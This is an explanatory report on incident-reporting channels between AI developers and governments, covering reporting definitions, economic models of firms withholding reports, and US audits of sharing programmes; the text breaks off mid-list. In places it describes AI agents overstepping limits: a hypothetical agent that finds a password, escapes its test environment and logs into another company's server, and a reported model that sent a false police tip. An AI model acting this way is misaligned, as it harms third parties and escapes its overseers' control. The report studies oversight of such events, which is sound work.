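# Standing incident channels between AI developers and governments

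## What a standing incident channel is and what it is for

A standing incident channel is an arrangement through which governments and AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, tell each other about things that have gone wrong or seem likely to. The two sides set it up in advance so that they don't have to create one during a crisis. They name the people who will answer, agree on how each side may use the information it receives, and use the channel regularly.

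Suppose an engineer at an AI developer gets an alert at two in the morning. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but it has found a password and logged in to another company's server. The engineer shuts the agent down and then has to decide whom to tell. The other company presumably needs to know, and so does somebody in government, but it isn't clear whether to contact the police, a cybersecurity agency, an intelligence agency or the office that deals with AI. The logs describe a security hole that still works, and they may contain some of the other company's data, so it isn't obvious how much of them the engineer may send. A hurried line about what the team already knew could turn up in a lawsuit two years later. The engineer also can't know whether the official who receives the report will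 offer help, warn other developers or open an investigation.

The United States was still designing its incident channel in late 2026. That October, a White House task force on AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

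Some evidence from computer security supports setting up a channel before an incident happens. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs national exercises in which agencies and companies rehearse their response to a large attack. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) found that established relationships are key to coordination, even in a highly technical and automated field. A rehearsal is only modest evidence about a real incident, and this one concerned cyberattacks. Still, the difficulties an engineer faces in an incident mostly involve people and permissions, and those don't change much when the system at fault is an AI model.

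### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably for what passes between companies and governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the fullest attempt to distinguish the three for AI. The Forum is an industry body that runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members, who include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

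Information sharing is the continuing exchange of threats, weaknesses and lessons, and it goes on whether or not anything has happened. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred. The law often requires it, though a firm can also report by choice. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it. The Forum compares them on four points:

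| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
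| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

In the engineer's case, response is shutting down the agent and helping the other company change its passwords that night. Reporting is notifying a regulator the next day. Sharing is telling rival developers a month later how the agent got out of its test environment.

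The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for keeping these apart. If something a firm says in a sharing forum can set off a legal duty to report, the firm will say less there. If firms must report a root cause before their engineers have found it, the reports will be wrong. And an authority that can receive reports may not have anyone able to act on them. These points are sensible, but the Forum has an interest in making them, because its members are the firms that would have to report and narrow reporting duties suit them. It told a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The distinction is older than the AI industry's interest in it. In testimony to a congressional committee about cybersecurity, Miller (2021) drew much the same line between reporting incidents and sharing threat information, and separated both from the notices that companies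 owe when they lose personal data. Miller pointed out that one incident can trigger more than one of these duties.

Response also has more parts than the Forum's table shows. CISA's (2025) draft national plan for cyber incidents describes four lines of effort: asset response (helping victims protect and repair their systems), threat response (investigating whoever did it), intelligence support, and the affected organisation's own work. Different agencies handle these, so an organisation may need to contact more than one.

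A standing channel may carry all three kinds of traffic. This is attractive because people who trade warnings every week already know each other when something serious happens. It also makes the rules especially important, because a firm that talks freely and often has to know which of its remarks count as a formal report.

### What a report is for

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments have tried to decide how soon an engineer should report an incident, and what the report should contain, without first asking what they want the report for. Healey cites the federal government's own count, which found 13 separate forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, three accept another agency's form. A company with customers abroad may also face the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and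 an Indian rule that requires reports within six hours. Officials keep trying to harmonise these requirements, and Healey thinks they will keep failing until they work out which decisions and actions each report should lead to. Those decisions and actions determine the deadline and the fields on the form.

The Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance, commenting on a proposed CISA reporting rule, named three purposes for reporting: supporting the organisation that reports, warning similar organisations in time for them to defend themselves, and analysing long-term trends. Healey's question has a different answer for each. A request for help has to arrive within hours and needs little beyond a contact and a description of what is failing. A warning to others needs the technical traces of the attack, which may take longer to find, and can usually omit the victim's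 name. Trend analysis can wait for months, but it needs the cause of each incident, recorded in categories that stay the same across reports. A single form due in six hours would work for requests for help but poorly for trend analysis.

On this view, some of the variation in existing rules is reasonable because the rules serve different purposes. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) explains that state data breach laws exist so that consumers can protect themselves against identity theft, while most federal rules inform regulators who manage risk. One would therefore expect their deadlines to differ. Deadlines run from one hour to 60 days, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, a law firm's summary of a federal review. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) puts consumer-protection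 and privacy reports at the slow end, between a week and two months. The variation in thresholds is harder to defend. One agency requires reports of a "serious impact", another of a "substantial loss" or a "disruption", and some require a report even when harm is only possible.

CISA's latest change to its incident reporting form is meant to help the agency spot attacks that may be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form now includes detail drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Reports from two victims are much easier to match when they describe the same method in the same vocabulary. At the time, the rule that would make reporting to CISA compulsory for critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House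 review.

One difficulty for Healey's approach is that a report made for one purpose can be used for another. Since September 2026, a single incident involving medical software in the European Union can trigger four notification deadlines at once, and Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, warns that the first filing may become the factual record that people check every later filing against. A firm that knows this will involve a lawyer in writing its first notice, even if the form exists only to get help quickly. With AI, officials in some cases also have not yet worked out what they would do with the information. Responding to a compromised server is routine, but there is no routine response to a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

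### Four kinds of event

An AI channel has to carry events that differ in who finds out first and who can do anything about it.

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has a model write its attack code. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the account and the requests, so it will often be the first to know, and it can close the account in minutes. But it can't arrest anybody, and the same people may sign up with a rival the next day, so the police and the other developers both need to be told. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy privately, and a victim will probably be the first to know about the misuse.

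Model theft is the unauthorised copying of weights that the developer meant to keep private. It differs from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, sometimes against the terms of the existing model's developer, without having its weights. The developer's security staff may catch the data leaving. If they miss it, an intelligence service that was already watching the thief could be the first to know. The developer can fix the security flaw but cannot get the copy back. Government is responsible for tracing the thief and preparing for what the thief might do, and it needs the developer's knowledge of the model to do this well. A one-way report to an authority works poorly here because each side has information the other needs.

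A dangerous capability discovery happens when testers find, before any harm has occurred, that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into widely used software. The testers may work for the developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute. The developer can delay the release or add safeguards, but the people best placed to reduce the wider danger, such as the maintainers of that software, work elsewhere and don't know about it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and a discovery fits none of these. A law that requires reporting only after an incident will miss it too. Sharing such a discovery counts as information sharing, for which the Frontier Model Forum gives the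 example of a developer voluntarily briefing an agency on a new capability or early test results.

The engineer's case is a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary federal practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, defines the term ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI). In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits the operator set, openly or implicitly, to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys malicious text planted on a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, where an AI system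 is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or information is the target, though one event can be both. In the engineer's case, the agent logged in to another company's server, so the developer had a control incident and the other company had a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without hacking anything, and the definition applies even if nobody outside the developer is harmed.

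The operator holds the logs, so it should be the first to know of an incident, provided somebody reads them. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it only in late September, and the department heard about the incident in early October. Outsiders can see an effect for months without suspecting that an AI agent caused it. The federal practices therefore advise developers to open a route for affected third parties to report to them, the reverse of the direction in which reports are usually expected to go.

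Under the same practices, a control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a firewall had blocked the agent's login, the event would have been a near-miss. The idea also applies to the other kinds of event, such as an attempted theft of weights that fails halfway.

The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near-misses better than mandatory reporting, because broad mandatory triggers would make serious reports harder to find among minor ones and make firms warier of passing on early warnings. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank whose work Hoefer cites, instead recommend expanding reporting regimes to cover near-misses. The Forum is probably right that broad triggers would produce too many minor reports, but voluntary sharing lets each firm decide whether anyone else learns of its near-misses,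 which are the events it can most easily keep to itself.

### The institutions that came first

Computer security has had bodies for this work since the 1980s. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no common place to exchange information. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the first computer emergency response team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. A CERT receives reports of computer incidents and coordinates the response, and many countries now have a national one. In 1998 a presidential directive, PDD-63, encouraged industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), member organisations through which firms in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange threat information. Columbia University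 SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) calls that directive the original White House cyber policy document and notes that it reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed, which partly explains why ISACs began as voluntary organisations. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, is now the central civilian agency in the American system.

These bodies also needed a way to mark how widely information may be shared. The Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government security centre devised in the early 2000s, does this with colours. Red restricts information to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, and green lets it circulate in the wider security community. Clear puts no limit on sharing, and the federal practices on control incidents carry that label. The labels have no legal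 force, but they work because recipients who ignore them are given little information afterwards.

### Liability, classification and free-riding

Each of the engineer's worries has a counterpart in the older institutions, and three of them recur often enough to test against the evidence.

Liability is the most obvious obstacle to candid reporting. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could want it as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies take this risk seriously. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the liability protections in the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). It is unclear whether those protections,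 which Congress wrote for cyber threats, would cover a report about a misbehaving AI agent.

Classification, meaning official secrecy, can stop both governments and developers from passing on warnings. An intelligence service that learns of a plan to steal a model may be unable to warn the developer's engineers because they lack security clearances. A developer that tells the government about a dangerous capability may find that officials want the details kept secret, and then be unable to warn other developers. A traffic-light colour doesn't solve this, because it only records an understanding between sender and recipient, while secrecy law carries criminal penalties.

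Free-riding means benefiting from others' reports while contributing none. A warning helps every developer, including those that never send one, while the firm that sends it bears the staff time, embarrassment and legal risk. There are few leading AI developers, so a silent one should be easy to notice. But they compete directly, so each has more to lose by admitting a failure to the others than a water company does by admitting one to a water company in the next state. Columbia University SIPA suggests mandatory incident reporting for sectors where the problem is that outsiders cannot see the risks, but says there is surprisingly little research on which markets are failing and how, except on software liability.

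## Economic models: why firms withhold incident information

A developer that reports an incident bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to others. If its agent has escaped from a test environment, the developer already knows how that happened, so it learns little from the report, while its rivals learn which setting to check and the government learns that such escapes occur. Economists expect firms to do too little of anything that burdens them and mostly benefits others. Developers therefore send too few reports, just as a factory owner spends too little on filtering smoke that drifts over someone else's town.

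A firm that discloses an incident may get something back, such as technical help or a reputation for candour. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) assumes that this benefit is smaller than the loss from disclosing. In its model, each of N firms either discloses what it knows or conceals it. In the simplest case, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. Concealing avoids L whatever the others do, so a selfish firm conceals, and if all of them reason this way, nobody learns anything. Yet if every firm disclosed, each would gain (N − 1)G and lose L, so all would be better off whenever (N − 1)G is greater than L. Game theorists call this an N-person prisoner's dilemma. L includes staff time, damage to the firm's reputation, and the customers it could have won by keeping quiet while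 the same attack hit a competitor.

### An invented example

Suppose five developers belong to a channel, and each has one incident it could report in every round. (The numbers here are made up.) Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 3, but raises each other member's by 2 and the government's by 4, for a total benefit of 12. The group as a whole gains from the report, but a selfish sender stays silent because it counts only its own loss. If all five report, each gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 5 per round, compared with 0 if none of them reports.

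Now suppose the members exclude any firm they catch withholding an incident. The exclusion lasts one round, and the firm loses the four reports it would have received, which are worth 8 in total. If p is the chance of being caught, withholding costs a firm 8p on average and reporting costs it 3, so reporting is the better choice once p exceeds 3/8. This threshold is very sensitive to the number of members and the cost of a report.

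| Members | Cost of a report | Total benefit of a report | Loss from exclusion | Silence stops paying when the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 3 | 22 | 18 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 8 | No chance is high enough |

Exclusion is a weak threat in a small group because an excluded member loses access to fewer reports. The ten-member row probably overstates the threat in large channels, since reports overlap, and Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a case in which each additional discloser adds less than the one before. The row with a cost of 9 is the most worrying because even certain detection wouldn't make a selfish developer send the report, though it would still be worth sending from society's point of view. The highest-cost reports are presumably about the worst incidents,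 so a channel that relies on exclusion could collect many minor reports and miss the serious ones.

The loss of 8 is also a high estimate. It assumes that an excluded member must keep sending reports to be readmitted. If it can stop, it saves 3, so it loses only 5 and the threshold rises to 3/5. The estimate also assumes that all four other members report. If only two do, the excluded member loses 4 and the threshold is 3/4. If only one does, it loses 2, which is less than the 3 it saves by not reporting, so the threat of exclusion does not deter it. Each member that stops reporting therefore gives the others less reason to report.

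### Security spending and competition

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, asked how sharing information affects the rest of a firm's security. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on protection. Spending more lowers a firm's chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A sharing rate between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of one firm's spending that also protects the other. Each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a breach.

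If somebody can enforce the sharing rate at no cost, each firm gets part of its protection from the other, spends no more than it would alone, and has lower total costs, but it isn't necessarily safer. In the simplest version of the model, the firms are exactly as secure as before and keep the saving. In one numerical example, a firm that stands to lose 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. With a different formula for the risk, the chance falls. The firms' savings are a poor guide for AI because Gordon and colleagues leave out harm to anyone outside the two firms, and much of the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall on outsiders.

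When Gordon and colleagues let the firms choose how much information to share, both share none. A firm that receives good information cuts its own spending and so has less of value to send back. Helping a partner therefore reduces what the helper later receives. Embarrassment and lawsuits play no part in this result, because sending information is free in the model. Gordon and colleagues also assume that neither firm profits from the other's breaches, so that they can study this subtler problem, but they note that rivalry would give firms another reason to withhold information.

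Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two firms that sell competing products. The firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share before they set prices. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and drive customers away. This risk had some basis in experience. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, which it accused of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

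Gal-Or and Ghose weigh the risk of leaks against a benefit that Gordon and colleagues omit. Customers who know that a firm learns from its competitor's incidents trust the firm's product more and buy more of it. If this effect is strong enough, firms share some information voluntarily, and sharing by one encourages the other to share and invest more. Stronger competition then leads to more sharing. A firm that shares makes its competitor's product more attractive, which lets the competitor raise its price and so lets the firm that shared raise its own. This easing of price competition is worth more when the two products compete more closely. The firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and much less than would be best for society.

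The result depends on customers reacting well to the sharing. If sharing lowers demand, neither firm shares anything. It isn't obvious which case fits AI. A bank choosing between two models might be reassured that their developers exchange incident reports, or might conclude that incidents are common.

### Remedies short of a law

Members of a standing channel deal with each other repeatedly, which Naghizadeh and Liu show can be enough to sustain sharing. Suppose the five developers agree to stop reporting permanently once they catch any one of them concealing an incident. Concealment saves a developer 3 once but risks a net gain of 5 in every later round. If the members always detect concealment, reporting is worthwhile for any developer that values a gain next round at 3/8 or more of the same gain today. For a developer that values next round's gain at nine-tenths of today's, reporting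 is worthwhile even if the others catch only one concealment in 15.

Surveys of security managers suggest that the hope of getting useful information back affects how much they share. But the theory also requires members to judge who is holding back, which nobody can observe directly. Naghizadeh and Liu propose either an assessor who rates each firm's reporting or a platform on which firms tell each other whom they suspect. Because ratings and suspicions are sometimes wrong, a real channel would need milder punishments than shutting down after one accusation. Reciprocity also works only if members value future reports, and a developer that expects the next six months to decide who leads the industry may not care much about losing reports next year.

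Exclusion is harder to use once the government is involved. Suppose the members have shut out a developer for concealing an incident, and a week later an agency learns of an attack that works against every developer. The agency can hardly leave the excluded developer unwarned, because its customers and perhaps the public would suffer too. The same goes for a company that never joined. In the example, if government warnings give everyone half the value of the members' reports, an excluded developer loses 4 instead of 8 and the threshold doubles to 3/4. If the warnings give everyone more than five-eighths of the value, a developer loses less from being excluded than from making a report, so exclusion never deters anyone. Exclusion also hurts the members who impose it. If the excluded developer stops reporting, each of the others loses 2 and the government loses 4.

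A sensible compromise would be to warn everyone about urgent dangers and reserve for contributors the benefits that can wait, such as detailed analysis, meetings and technical help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes tiered access among the arrangements that an information-sharing body for AI might explore. However, tiered access would motivate firms to contribute only if they valued these benefits, and a rich developer with its own security researchers may not.

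The same agenda mentions membership fees. A flat fee can pay for staff to sort the reports, but it gives members no more reason to report. A refundable deposit would work better. If each developer in the example deposited 4 per round and got it back on filing a report, a developer that stayed silent would lose 4 to save 3. But a developer with nothing to report would also lose its deposit, so it would be tempted to invent something.

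Anonymity reduces what a firm loses by reporting. If embarrassment and legal exposure make up 2 of the 3 units lost, a firm that reports anonymously loses only 1, and the threshold for exclusion falls from 3/8 to 1/8. Reporting is still a small loss to the sender, so firms need another incentive as well. Complete anonymity also undermines reciprocity and exclusion, because members can't tell who has contributed. A coordinator that receives the reports and passes them on could get around this by removing the names but keeping its own record of who sent what.

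*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, recommends anonymised reporting to a government-run database, which would give the industry trend analyses and bulletins on good practice in return. The proposal says firms bury the findings of investigations because they might be used as evidence of negligence, and anonymised reporting would help with this. But if every developer gets the bulletins whether or not it reports, the bulletins give no individual developer a reason to contribute.

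A subsidy looks easy in the example, because the government gains 4 from each report and could pay the sender slightly more than 3 and still come out ahead. Gordon and colleagues describe a more exact scheme, in which the sharing body charges each member for the breach losses that the other members actually suffer. It also pays each member a fixed sum equal to the others' expected losses if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that withholds a useful warning then pays for the damage, and if everyone behaves well, the charges and payments cancel out on average. Gal-Or and Ghose propose a similar subsidy financed by a fixed tax.

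In their basic form, both schemes require an administrator who knows how each firm's choices affect every firm's risks and profits. Gal-Or and Ghose concede that a government with this information could simply order firms to adopt the right level of security. Cruder payments are easier to administer but may backfire. A fee for each report would attract trivial reports, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

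### A legal duty and its enforcement

Where firms lack an incentive to report incidents, a law can penalise them for not reporting. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a duty to report breaches to an authority that uses the reports to advise other firms. The paper and its 2016 journal version both broadly conclude that a regulator may find it hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

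The model has two firms whose systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. A firm may not notice a breach, and Laube and Böhme assume in their illustrations that a fifth go unnoticed. If the firm does notice, it decides whether to report the breach and bear the cost of disclosure. The regulator audits some of the firms that haven't reported, and an audit always finds a breach if there was one. A firm whose breach is found this way bears the disclosure cost and also pays a sanction.

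A firm that knows of a breach therefore compares the certain cost of disclosure, D, with some chance of incurring both D and the sanction, S. It reports if the chance of an audit is at least D/(D + S), so without audits a sanction of any size has no effect. In the invented example, where D is 3 and S is 8, the threshold is 3/11. This is lower than the 3/8 needed for exclusion because a firm that is caught also suffers the exposure it was trying to avoid.

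Laube and Böhme object to threatening an enormous sanction and auditing hardly any firms, because an audit can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Heavy sanctions therefore punish honest firms too, and may push them to spend more on security than it is worth. Lower sanctions require more audits. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. For Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, their method gives over 40,000 audits.

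They conclude that a duty to report breaches helps most where breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure is cheap, firms reliably detect their own breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They found no empirical evidence that authorities are good at this, and they consider such laws questionable without it.

A reporting duty can also lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, according to Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015). This may matter less for AI agents, where detection is often weak. For example, Anthropic did not notice until late September 2026 that its model had sent a false police tip in July.

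The German calculation is much more favorable for AI, since a regulator could audit five developers every year. But the assumption that an audit always finds the incident fits AI poorly, because an auditor would have to search the records of an enormous number of agent runs for an action that the developer itself may have missed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a mixed system, with compulsory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models. The voluntary reports would give an authority a second source for checking whether a developer had left an incident unreported.

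### Few developers, close rivals and outsiders

Because there are few leading developers, it is easy to notice when one stays silent, but anonymous reports are also easier to trace. If one of five developers sends an unsigned report, each of the others has only four candidates to consider, and a mention of the model's tools or test environment may well identify the sender.

 

A firm loses more by reporting an incident when the recipients are its rivals. Suppose the sender in the example counts a quarter of its rivals' gain as its own loss, because they all want the same customers. The four rivals together gain 8, so the sender now loses 5 by reporting instead of 3, and the threshold for exclusion rises from 3/8 to 5/8. The strength of this effect probably depends on the incident. *The California Report* expects reporting to work better for risks that the reporters have a common interest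 in controlling, or where a safe harbour (a legal promise not to use a report against its sender) protects them. Every developer has reason to fear state-backed theft of model weights, but a failure in one developer's safeguards may benefit its competitors. Developers will therefore probably share warnings about theft more readily than accounts of their own mistakes.

Competitors who exchange information must also consider antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) favours an exemption for exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Gal-Or and Ghose's model supports a narrow exemption of this kind, since firms that use a sharing body to agree on prices can leave society worse off.

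The models mostly ignore companies outside the channel. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an ISAC for AI that would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, large cloud providers and US security agencies. Including the agencies would fill what the proposal sees as a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which has no government participation. But many developers of open-weight models would remain outside. They could use any warning that became public without sending any themselves, and threatening to exclude them would have no effect. In the example, a sixth developer that receives a report without belonging to the channel raises the total benefit from 12 to 14 but gives the sender no new reason to report. Withholding warnings from such developers could still be a mistake, because they can't recall downloaded weights and so need to hear about a danger before release.

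### How much evidence supports the models

Few of these models have been tested against data. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues called for rigorous studies of sharing organisations, and Gal-Or and Ghose repeated the call two years later. Laube and Böhme's 2017 survey, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that empirical validation is often missing and that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial.

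The limited evidence available fits these models. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Free-riding could explain this, but so could companies thinking their incidents were trivial or never having heard of an ISAC. Amir and colleagues (2018) compared US firms that withheld news of cyberattacks from investors with firms that disclosed it. The withholding firms had fewer analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of litigation, which supports the idea that firms keep quiet when they are unlikely to be found out. However, the study concerns disclosure to investors rather than to an ISAC, and researchers can study concealed attacks only if they have come to light.

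Nobody has measured the equivalents of the invented example's 3, 2 and 4 for an AI developer, so the models can't predict how many reports a channel would receive or how large a penalty it would need. They are more useful for checking whether a proposed remedy gives anyone a reason to report. They also cover little of the government's side of the exchange. Laube and Böhme let the quality of the authority's advice vary, but none of these models includes a government with its own intelligence to trade. In the example, if the government gave contributors information worth another 4 per round, an excluded firm would lose 12 instead of 8, and firms would no longer gain by staying silent once the chance of being caught reached 1/4. This would work only for information that the government could safely withhold from everyone else.

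## Government audits of ISACs and CISA programmes

The economic models help explain why a firm might keep an incident to itself, but they barely cover whether authorities make good use of the reports they receive. American auditors have examined the government's sharing programmes for more than twenty years, and their work is probably the closest thing to evidence on that question. Most of it covers who took part, what they complained about and whether agencies obeyed the law, with very little on whether sharing stopped an attack.

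### The ISACs in 2004

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Dacey, 2004) presents early results from GAO's review of the 15 ISACs that then existed. GAO staff asked officials from each ISAC a structured set of questions but did not check the figures they received.

A council representing many of the ISACs said that its members, all less than five years old, could reach about 65% of the country's private critical infrastructure. This meant only that they could get a message out, and the ISACs measured their coverage in different ways. In banking and finance, about a third of more than 25,000 firms received urgent alerts through their trade associations, but a firm could receive these alerts without ever having sent the ISAC anything.

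The ISACs said that too few firms had joined, trust was still weak, money was short and responsibilities were unclear. The confusion about responsibilities is understandable, because the 1998 directive suggested some activities for ISACs but left their design to industry, and the directive that replaced it in 2003 suggested none. Between the two directives, Congress moved most of the FBI centre that was supposed to receive the ISACs' incident reports into the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so an ISAC with good contacts at the FBI presumably had to build new ones at DHS.

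Some ISACs dealt with the shortage of money by charging for better service. The Financial Services ISAC had five membership levels, ranging from free to $50,000 a year, and the most expensive came with the most analysis. Some people now propose similar tiered access for AI, but the ISAC's tiers depended on fees and not on reporting, so a bank could buy the top tier without ever disclosing an incident.

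The Telecommunications ISAC was closer to a standing incident channel. DHS supplied its premises, tools and round-the-clock watch staff, while companies supplied representatives who could reach the right people in their own firms. A similar arrangement for AI would be fairly cheap to set up because there are so few leading developers.

### What agencies and industry said in 2023

GAO returned to the subject in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). It asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies (two ISACs, four industry councils and a council of state and local governments) open questions about what helped and hindered sharing. It then sorted the answers into categories and reported the difficulties that at least seven of the 21 had named.

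| Difficulty | Agencies naming it (of 14) | Outside bodies naming it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late information | 7 | 3 |
| Limited voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | 0 |
| Information that recipients cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies complained that companies volunteer too little information, but none of the outside bodies did. The outside bodies were more likely than the agencies to complain that the information they receive is no use to them. Only seven outside bodies were interviewed, and people may have problems they don't mention in an open interview, so these differences are weak evidence that each side blames the other. The outside bodies GAO spoke to represent companies, so a company that had never joined one had little chance to explain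 why.

Twenty of the 21 said that strong relationships help. Treasury officials, for example, said they benefited from close ties to the financial sector's ISAC and council, but couldn't build close relationships with every firm in the sector. This should be easier with AI, where an official could get to know the security chief of every leading developer within a few weeks. The complaints about money also apply less to AI developers. One outside body said that companies in its sector often have 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity staff, which isn't true of a firm that trains advanced models.

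Companies made little use of some programmes. CISA told the auditors that it received very few reports through its voluntary incident reporting system. Its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which checked companies' network traffic against classified and unclassified signs of attack, had about 15 participants in October 2022. Of the more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas companies that could join a Department of Energy detection programme, 68 had done so, or about 2%. Companies seem likelier to have stayed out of the last two programmes because they thought the protection wasn't worth the trouble or couldn't afford it. Free-riding is a weaker explanation, because both programmes protect the companies that join them.

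### Late, classified and without context

Attackers targeted US election officials in October 2021, and the FBI shared information about the attacks in March 2022. An industry council told GAO that the information would have been more useful closer to the time of the attacks. Officials responsible for the health sector said that CISA and the FBI sometimes took weeks to tell them about an incident in that sector.

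Secrecy also kept warnings from the people who needed them. Some agencies gave classified briefings that only companies with cleared staff could attend. Intelligence reports often conceal the names of American companies, and the Transportation Security Administration found it hard to get those names revealed, so it could know that hackers had targeted a transport company without knowing which one to warn. If the same thing happened with model theft, an agency could warn all the leading developers, provided it had permission to tell them anything. An industry council also said that American companies with an international presence couldn't always get restricted information. This problem may be harder to deal with, because the large AI developers have offices and staff abroad.

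Federal agencies have much the same complaints about one another. Under the 2015 Act, the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of seven departments and offices reported jointly to Congress every two years. The latest of these reports, IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. A Treasury security centre said that it received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Treasury also said that other agencies' information was typically classified and often arrived without context once declassified. The Commerce Department couldn't tell whether many of the indicators it received were still relevant. The Defense Intelligence Agency said that it could not act on inaccurate information another agency had sent it in May 2023. Many of these offices have cleared staff and secure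 networks, so a private company would presumably do no better.

Yet the inspectors general also concluded that agencies generally shared information in a timely way. They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or as quickly as was operationally possible, so a warning could take two months to clear and still be timely if nobody could have cleared it faster. But a company under attack would care whether the warning came before the attack. An agreement for an AI channel should therefore set its deadlines by what the recipient needs, and allow a short unclassified warning to go out before the full explanation is ready.

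CISA has since stopped sending classified indicators to companies. It shared 2,315 with a small number of infrastructure partners in 2023 and none in 2024, because it decided that any assumed successes did not justify the technology and staff costs. It still holds classified briefings.

### How Automated Indicator Sharing works

The best-documented federal sharing programme is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the government launched in 2016 to meet a requirement of the 2015 Act. It is free and voluntary. Its members exchange indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as the internet address it came from or the signature of a malicious file, and defensive measures against them. An indicator passes through the system in these steps:

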